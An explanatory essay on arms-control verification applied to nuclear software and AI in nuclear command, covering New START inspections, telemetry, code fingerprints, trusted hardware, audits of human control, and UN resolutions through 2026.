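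Counting launchers became a less accurate way to measure arsenals once missiles carried several warheads, because satellites can't see how many are inside a nose cone. The 1991 START I treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and applied it to every deployed missile of that type. New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced it, counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted a bomber as one warhead however many bombs it could carry. Negotiators accepted some inaccuracy in exchange for rules that were easy to check.

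Counting actual warheads required inspections. Under New START, each side could inspect the other's bases for deployed weapons up to ten times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on its front end, under covers that hid their shape. If a state had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten missiles chosen at random would include at least one of these 65 per cent of the time, and twenty would do so 88 per cent of the time. Cheating on fewer missiles would lower the risk of detection, but the state would gain less.

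Inspectors could also identify missiles they weren't allowed to see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range Topol, and the two looked alike in their launch canisters. An SS-20 carried three warheads and a Topol one, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite this case as an example of how treaty checks have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. AI has no equivalent, because methods for finding out what happens inside a neural network are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

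Ordinary software is easier to understand than a neural network, but a new guidance program, like the corrected Minuteman code, leaves the silo, the missile and the number of warheads unchanged. A new launch rule may leave even less trace, since it could be a changed setting or a written order. Outsiders infer that China is moving toward launch on warning partly from its new satellites and silos, but a state that already had such equipment could make the same change without building anything.

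### What flight data revealed

During a test, a missile radios measurements of its flight, called telemetry, to the ground. Each superpower intercepted the other's telemetry during the Cold War. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred both sides from encrypting most of it and required them to exchange recordings after flight tests.

The recordings helped each side check the treaty's limits on payload and warheads. An accelerometer on a missile above the atmosphere measures thrust divided by mass. In an invented example, the last stage produces 100,000 newtons of thrust and the reading is 50 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out, so the stage and its payload have a mass of 2,000 kilograms. If the empty stage accounts for 800, the payload is 1,200. A reading of 40 in a later test would mean a total of 2,500 kilograms and a payload of 1,700. Analysts could also count the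 small manoeuvres that a missile makes as it releases each warhead.

The recordings were much less useful for judging accuracy, which is measured by how far the warhead lands from an aim point that only the tester knows for certain. Analysts could estimate the errors of the guidance instruments from the telemetry, but their estimates could be badly wrong. In 1985 the Central Intelligence Agency reportedly concluded that the Soviet SS-19 was considerably less accurate than it had believed, after American officials had for years cited the missile as a threat to Minuteman silos.

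Telemetry also records only what a program does on one flight, not the program itself. The Pentagon found the arithmetic errors in Minuteman's code because it knew where the warheads should have landed. A Russian analyst with a full recording of the same flight would not have known this.

New START kept a smaller exchange of flight-test data, covering up to five launches a year on each side. Each country chose which of its own tests to share, so it could leave out a flight that tried new software. The treaty didn't limit payload, so neither side needed the data to check compliance, and the exchange was mainly a gesture of openness.

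### What remains after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the United States and Russia last inspected each other's missiles under it. They suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and that June the United States stopped sharing telemetry and most of its notifications.

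The United States and Russia can still watch each other by satellite, but their New START promises not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or hide missiles to defeat verification expired with the treaty. A separate 1988 agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the launch area and expected impact area. This prevents a test from looking like an attack, but it doesn't cover the missile's software. The hotline between Washington and Moscow doesn't depend on New START either.

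In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The two governments had not formalised the offer when the treaty ended. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Armageddon on Autopilot*, a translated version of their article, hold Russia primarily responsible for the treaty's expiry. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association criticises Washington, which promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control after February but, he wrote, had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons by September 2026. The two judgements are compatible because Kimball's concerns what happened after the treaty ended.

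China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear force, so there is less to restore. American and Chinese officials held arms-control consultations in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. China did notify the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

Wider forums have made little more progress. A conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). That October, China and Russia voted against Japan's annual disarmament resolution, and the United States abstained. The resolution called on nuclear states to meet their obligation to negotiate.

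### Testing the proposed limits

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI governance. Many of them point out that verification is difficult because software is intangible, changes quickly and can serve civilian and military purposes. The same difficulties apply to most limits that people have proposed, or might propose, for nuclear software.

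| Proposed limit | What a state would promise | What others could observe | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | To run only code that inspectors have read | The copy that it shows them | Load a different program afterwards |
| Digital fingerprints | To run only approved programs | A short number computed from each program | Make the computer report the approved number while running something else |
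| Audits of human control | To leave nuclear decisions to people | Procedures, records and drills | Stage the drills, or keep people who approve whatever the machine recommends |
| Automated "firebreaks" | To block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation | Designs and demonstrations | Install a way round the block |
| Ban on cyber attacks against NC3 | Not to attack a rival's command system | Intrusions that the victim finds and can trace | Stay hidden, or describe an intrusion as spying |
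| Limits on anti-satellite tests | Not to destroy satellites in tests | Launches and debris | Practise near misses, or test the weapon as missile defence |
| Limits on hardware | To stay below a number of warheads, launchers or interceptors | Most of the objects | Hide some, or improve the software on those the treaty allows |

### Why showing code may weaken a force

Inspecting code can make some software less valuable, because its value depends on the rival not knowing how it works. Counting warheads doesn't raise this problem, since a state can let an inspector count them without making them any less likely to work.

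Missile defence is the clearest case. In the earlier example of 45 warheads hidden among decoys, the defence was nearly useless if its software couldn't pick out the warheads. A rival that had inspected the code would know which features the program looks for and could build decoys to match. The inspection would leave the defender with much less protection. Warning software has a similar weakness, because an attacker who knew which signals it ignored could try to make a launch look like one of them.

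Code also contains mistakes, and the owner's main advantage in finding them is sole access to the source code. By allowing an inspection, the owner would give up that advantage, and the inspecting side would need to find only one flaw that the owner had missed.

The harm from revealing software varies with its kind. Good encryption remains secure when everyone knows the method, as long as the keys stay secret, so in principle a state could reveal its encryption method without great loss. A rival couldn't use guidance code to stop a missile in flight, but it might learn how accurate the missile was and either be alarmed or conclude that its silos were safer than it had feared.

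Inspectors might not learn much from reading the code. A team could read Minuteman III's old guidance program in weeks, but the owners' own checks missed errors in its replacement. Modern command systems are far larger. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the code they were shown matched the code in the missile, which they could not do by reading it more carefully.

### Fingerprints and trusted devices

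A digital fingerprint is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the number completely. With the widely used SHA-256 formula, the chance that two different files have the same fingerprint by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A state could give its rival the fingerprint of an approved program without handing over the program, and inspectors could later check whether the program still matched it.

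The mathematics of this scheme is strong, but the computer that calculates the fingerprint could be rigged to store the approved number and display it on request. A matching fingerprint also proves only that a program is unchanged. To know that the program obeyed a limit in the first place, someone on the other side would have had to read it.

Each security update would change the software's fingerprint, so the owner would have to report it, and a rival might learn from frequent reports which systems had problems. Guidance programs also use target data and gravity maps. A treaty that covered these files would require states to report every change of target, but one that left them out would let states improve accuracy without violating it.

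A state could at least deposit a fingerprint of its program today and reveal the program in ten years, once it is obsolete, to prove what it had been running. This would not reassure anyone in a crisis this year, but a record of honest disclosures might make the state's later promises more believable.

The problem of computers giving false reports would disappear if both sides trusted the device that did the checking. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes such a device for AI chips. A small processor, sealed in with the chip, would report whether the chip's work followed agreed rules. Rivals would first have to believe that nobody had built a secret weakness into the design, and they have reason to worry. The paper cites old suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption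 standards.

They suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify each choice to one another. If that required too much trust, each bloc could build its own processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different answers. Both processors would still need a sealed case that each side trusted, perhaps one case inside another, each made by a different bloc.

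Aarne and Petrie also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, such as one in a thousand. That would give a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged device if 1,000 were rigged. A missile force has far fewer computers, so inspectors would have to check a larger share. If ten missiles out of 400 ran a forbidden program, opening 20 at random would expose at least one about 40 per cent of the time. If all 400 ran it, opening one would be enough, provided the device correctly reported what it was running.

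The scheme fits data centres much better than weapons. It is designed for the most powerful AI chips and would not cover small amounts of computing power, and a missile's guidance needs very little. A government would also hesitate to put a partly foreign device inside a launch system. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in such a processor to restrict the other's chips, and in a nuclear force the same flaw could prevent retaliation. The most plausible nuclear use is probably in the large computers that analyse intelligence and warning data.

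### Checking that people decide

Kimball wants military officials in nuclear-armed states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and wants independent auditors to check their practices. Auditors would first need a definition of human control, and states have not agreed on one.

A person in the loop may have little real control over a decision based on AI assessments. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI could also speed up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. The American non-profit recommends fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how a country's nuclear systems might lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s. The organisation warns that older reviews assumed systems mostly behaved as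 designed and engineers could test them adequately, and that AI may make both assumptions false.

Auditors could measure part of human control by slipping convincing false alarms into drills. If a crew rejected 50 out of 50, auditors could be 95 per cent confident that it would wrongly accept fewer than about 6 per cent of such alarms. Bringing that figure down to 1 per cent would take about 300 false alarms, all rejected. Crews who knew they were in a drill might also be unusually careful.

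A country's own auditors could inspect secret systems that it would never show a foreigner, so national reviews are the practical way to make a nuclear force safer. They are weak verification, because a rival would have to trust both the auditors and the government that appointed them. Reviews might still help if several countries agreed to use the same questions and published the parts that revealed no secrets.

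A government's own statements can't replace inspection. Some governments might hide automation to avoid criticism, and others might claim automation they don't have because the threat of an automatic launch could make a rival back down, as Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* (2026) reported from Schwartz and Horowitz's article. A bluffing state would have another reason to refuse inspectors, since an audit could expose the bluff and end its advantage.

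### Firebreaks and bans on cyber attacks

Kimball also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He doesn't say how they would work. One simple version would be a program that blocks any AI-generated cyber attack on a nuclear command system until a person approves it.

Such a program would have to distinguish nuclear systems from others. Where nuclear and conventional forces share satellites and communication links, an attacker often won't know which systems are nuclear. A defender could give its rival a list of systems to avoid, but the rival could also use it to choose targets. Limiting the list to systems the rival must already know about, such as large warning radars, would reduce that risk.

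Governments have little reason to cheat on firebreaks in peacetime, since no government wants its own software to start a nuclear crisis. In a war, however, a commander might want to remove the delay. Hatz discusses research by Ding on American cooperation over nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing firebreaks buried in command software would probably take similar trust, though a general description would be easier to share than a working design.

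A ban on cyber attacks against NC3 would be easier to write than to verify. The victim might not find an intrusion, might not be able to trace it, and couldn't easily prove that the intruder meant to do more than spy. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is breaking the ban, and that it would have a 20 per cent chance of detecting a violation within a year. If it finds nothing after a year, it should still put the chance of cheating at about 44 per cent.

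Banning all intrusions would remove the argument about spying, but states are unlikely to give up intelligence on the weapons they fear most. If only attacks were banned, a state could keep hidden access for a war and comply until it used that access. Such a ban might still influence military lawyers and planners, and it would give other countries clear grounds to condemn an attack that became public.

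### Limits on tests and hardware

Anti-satellite tests are much easier to monitor. China's 2007 test left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, and Russia's 2021 test left about 1,500. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against.

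A ban on destructive anti-satellite tests wouldn't cover jamming or hacking, and it would leave existing weapons in place. A state could still practise by aiming a missile at an empty point in space or by testing a missile-defence interceptor. But the ban would limit software indirectly, because a state that had never hit a satellite with a new interceptor would be less sure that its control program worked.

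Limits on missile flights could restrain guidance software in the same way, since engineers can't have much confidence in a new program until they have flown it several times. Rivals can detect long-range tests by satellite and radar. If a treaty allowed two flights a year of each type of missile, a state might need more than five years to be reasonably sure of a new program. But the limit would also delay the discovery of faults in safety features, and it would hurt a state with an unproven missile more than one whose missiles had flown for decades.

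The prospects for such a deal in space have worsened at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space without a vote. In 2025 the United States asked for a vote, and the resolution passed by 177 to 2, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks the votes.

A treaty could also limit the hardware that runs the software instead of the software itself, which would cap the damage even if the software kept improving. Suppose a state has 400 silos and its rival may deploy only 300 warheads. If each warhead had a 60 per cent chance of destroying a silo, the rival could expect to destroy 180. Perfect guidance would raise this to 300, leaving 100 silos. Without a limit, the rival could build 400 warheads and, with perfect guidance, destroy every silo.

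A cap on missile-defence interceptors would work the same way, since a defence with 40 interceptors can stop at most 40 warheads. Interceptors in orbit would be easy to count, but ground-based ones would need inspections like those New START used for missiles.

Writers on AI have reached similar conclusions. According to Hatz's review, Baker argues that states could make AI treaties no harder to verify than agreements nuclear inspectors have handled before, if they concentrated on computer chips and prepared the methods in advance. Hickey draws on the INF Treaty to recommend designing AI systems so that inspectors can tell permitted ones from forbidden ones. Others argue that the supply of advanced chips could be controlled like the supply of uranium, because few companies make the chips. But unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and anyone who steals a trained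 model can copy it without making another chip.

Controls on chips would do little to restrain most nuclear software. Minuteman's guidance has always run on tiny computers, and the decision to launch on warning needs no advanced chips. Such controls might slow the use of very large AI models to search for mobile missiles, but companies and hospitals would use the same chips, so a state could say that any particular data center was civilian.

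### Pledges and votes

The agreements governments have made so far include no way to check compliance. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control or say how either country would demonstrate it.

In 2025 Mexico proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, 2025), and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9.

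Nine states voted against the resolution in the UN General Assembly: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. France, Britain and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use, so their votes can't simply mean that they want machines to decide. They may have objected to other states setting rules for their nuclear forces, or to oversight of the entire command system rather than only the decision to launch.

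Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) stresses the resolution's practical purpose of encouraging states to study the dangers together, including the risk that false or corrupted data could mislead leaders. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that year. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from an Indian think tank, calls the nuclear resolution a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

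| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, disarmament committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Military AI in general, disarmament committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| Japan's disarmament resolution, disarmament committee, October 2026 | 150 | 7 | 25 |
| Russia's resolution on civilian AI, development committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 |

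The 2025 resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). In another vote that autumn, states strongly backed limits on conventional weapons that choose their own targets, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2026). They disagreed sharply about who should govern AI. Russia won a much narrower vote for a resolution on sharing AI technology, which explicitly excluded military uses, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). CNews also reported that at the Security Council in September the US representative firmly rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation.

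Countries without nuclear weapons have pressed hardest. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons ended a conference in New York by asking all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). All nine states that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons stayed away, as ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported. The call added to the political pressure but committed none of the states that could act on it.

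### The Rome appeal and the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Experts outside government made more detailed proposals in 2026. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear specialists issued an appeal from Rome asking governments to work with AI developers and researchers to avoid reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. Kimball, who took part in a panel on the subject that month, proposes that the major nuclear states start with a formal commitment to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. He also proposes further steps, such as firebreaks and audits, which would make the commitment more concrete.

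A dialogue between experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing produced narrower proposals in September, according to BOL News. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on another country's nuclear command system or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested a similar rule, along with a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and a common definition of "meaningful human control". Without a shared definition, both governments could claim to comply while giving their machines very different powers.

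Sisson's rule is narrower than a ban on cyber attacks against NC3, since a person could still order one. It addresses a danger the experts described, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for a deliberate attack. The rule is easier to accept because a state can follow it without giving up any weapon. However, a victim would see the same damage whether a person or a program had started the attack.

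Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, but the other side might not believe the explanation. Suppose the victim puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. If a guilty government would call the attack an accident 90 per cent of the time, and an innocent one always would, the call lowers the estimate only to 28 per cent. The caller would do better to also do something that a guilty government would usually avoid, such as shutting down the program or handing over its records. If innocent governments did this 80 per cent of the time and guilty ones 10 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent.

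Neither government had adopted the proposals when BOL News reported them. After Trump and Xi met later that month, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel resembles part of Jiang's proposal. Experts have questioned how well the existing U.S.-China military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis, so a new one would need officers who answer at any hour and have permission to speak.

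### Whether an unverified pledge is worth having

Nuclear powers have already tried an unverified limit on missile software. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop routinely aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries, and the United States and China made a similar agreement in 1998. No country could check another's settings, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes.

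The agreement did almost nothing to prevent a deliberate attack. It may have reduced the harm from an accident, since American planners set their land-based missiles to fall in the ocean by default. That benefit didn't depend on verification, because the United States had its own reasons for this default. Critics, including Bruce Blair, objected that the pledge encouraged the public to think the danger had passed.

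A state has reason to break a pledge when the gain from cheating is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the gain is 5 and the penalty is 50, inspectors need a better than 10 per cent chance of detecting cheating to deter it. Warhead inspections could provide that. The chance of finding hidden software may be close to zero, so a pledge to limit it would probably last only if the state had little to gain by breaking it.

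Supporters of pledges on human control can argue that most leaders would gain nothing from a machine that might start a nuclear war without them. A public promise also influences what engineers build and gives officials grounds to object to proposals that go beyond it. Hatz reports that when formal verification is impractical, writers on AI arms control recommend norms, openness and contact among experts, all of which the nuclear powers used during the Cold War. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and discuss such confidence-building measures as another tool.

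Unverified reductions have sometimes been surprisingly large. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw and destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both countries made large cuts, although American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its promises, and they had no way to settle the matter.

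The case against unverified limits relies on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing it, and governments that trusted the Soviet promise were less prepared than they would have been without it. An unverified limit may also constrain the United States more than Russia or China, because a violation there is more likely to reach Congress or the press.

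Both precedents involved physical weapons, which at least leave factories and storage sites for spies to find. Breaking a pledge on software would leave less evidence, so the pledge would depend more on each state's own reasons for keeping it. The United States, with its submarines, gives up little by promising human control, whereas Russia built Perimeter in case a strike killed its leaders. Even so, Russia might be able to sign without changing anything, since Perimeter's few duty officers would count as human control under a loosely worded pledge.
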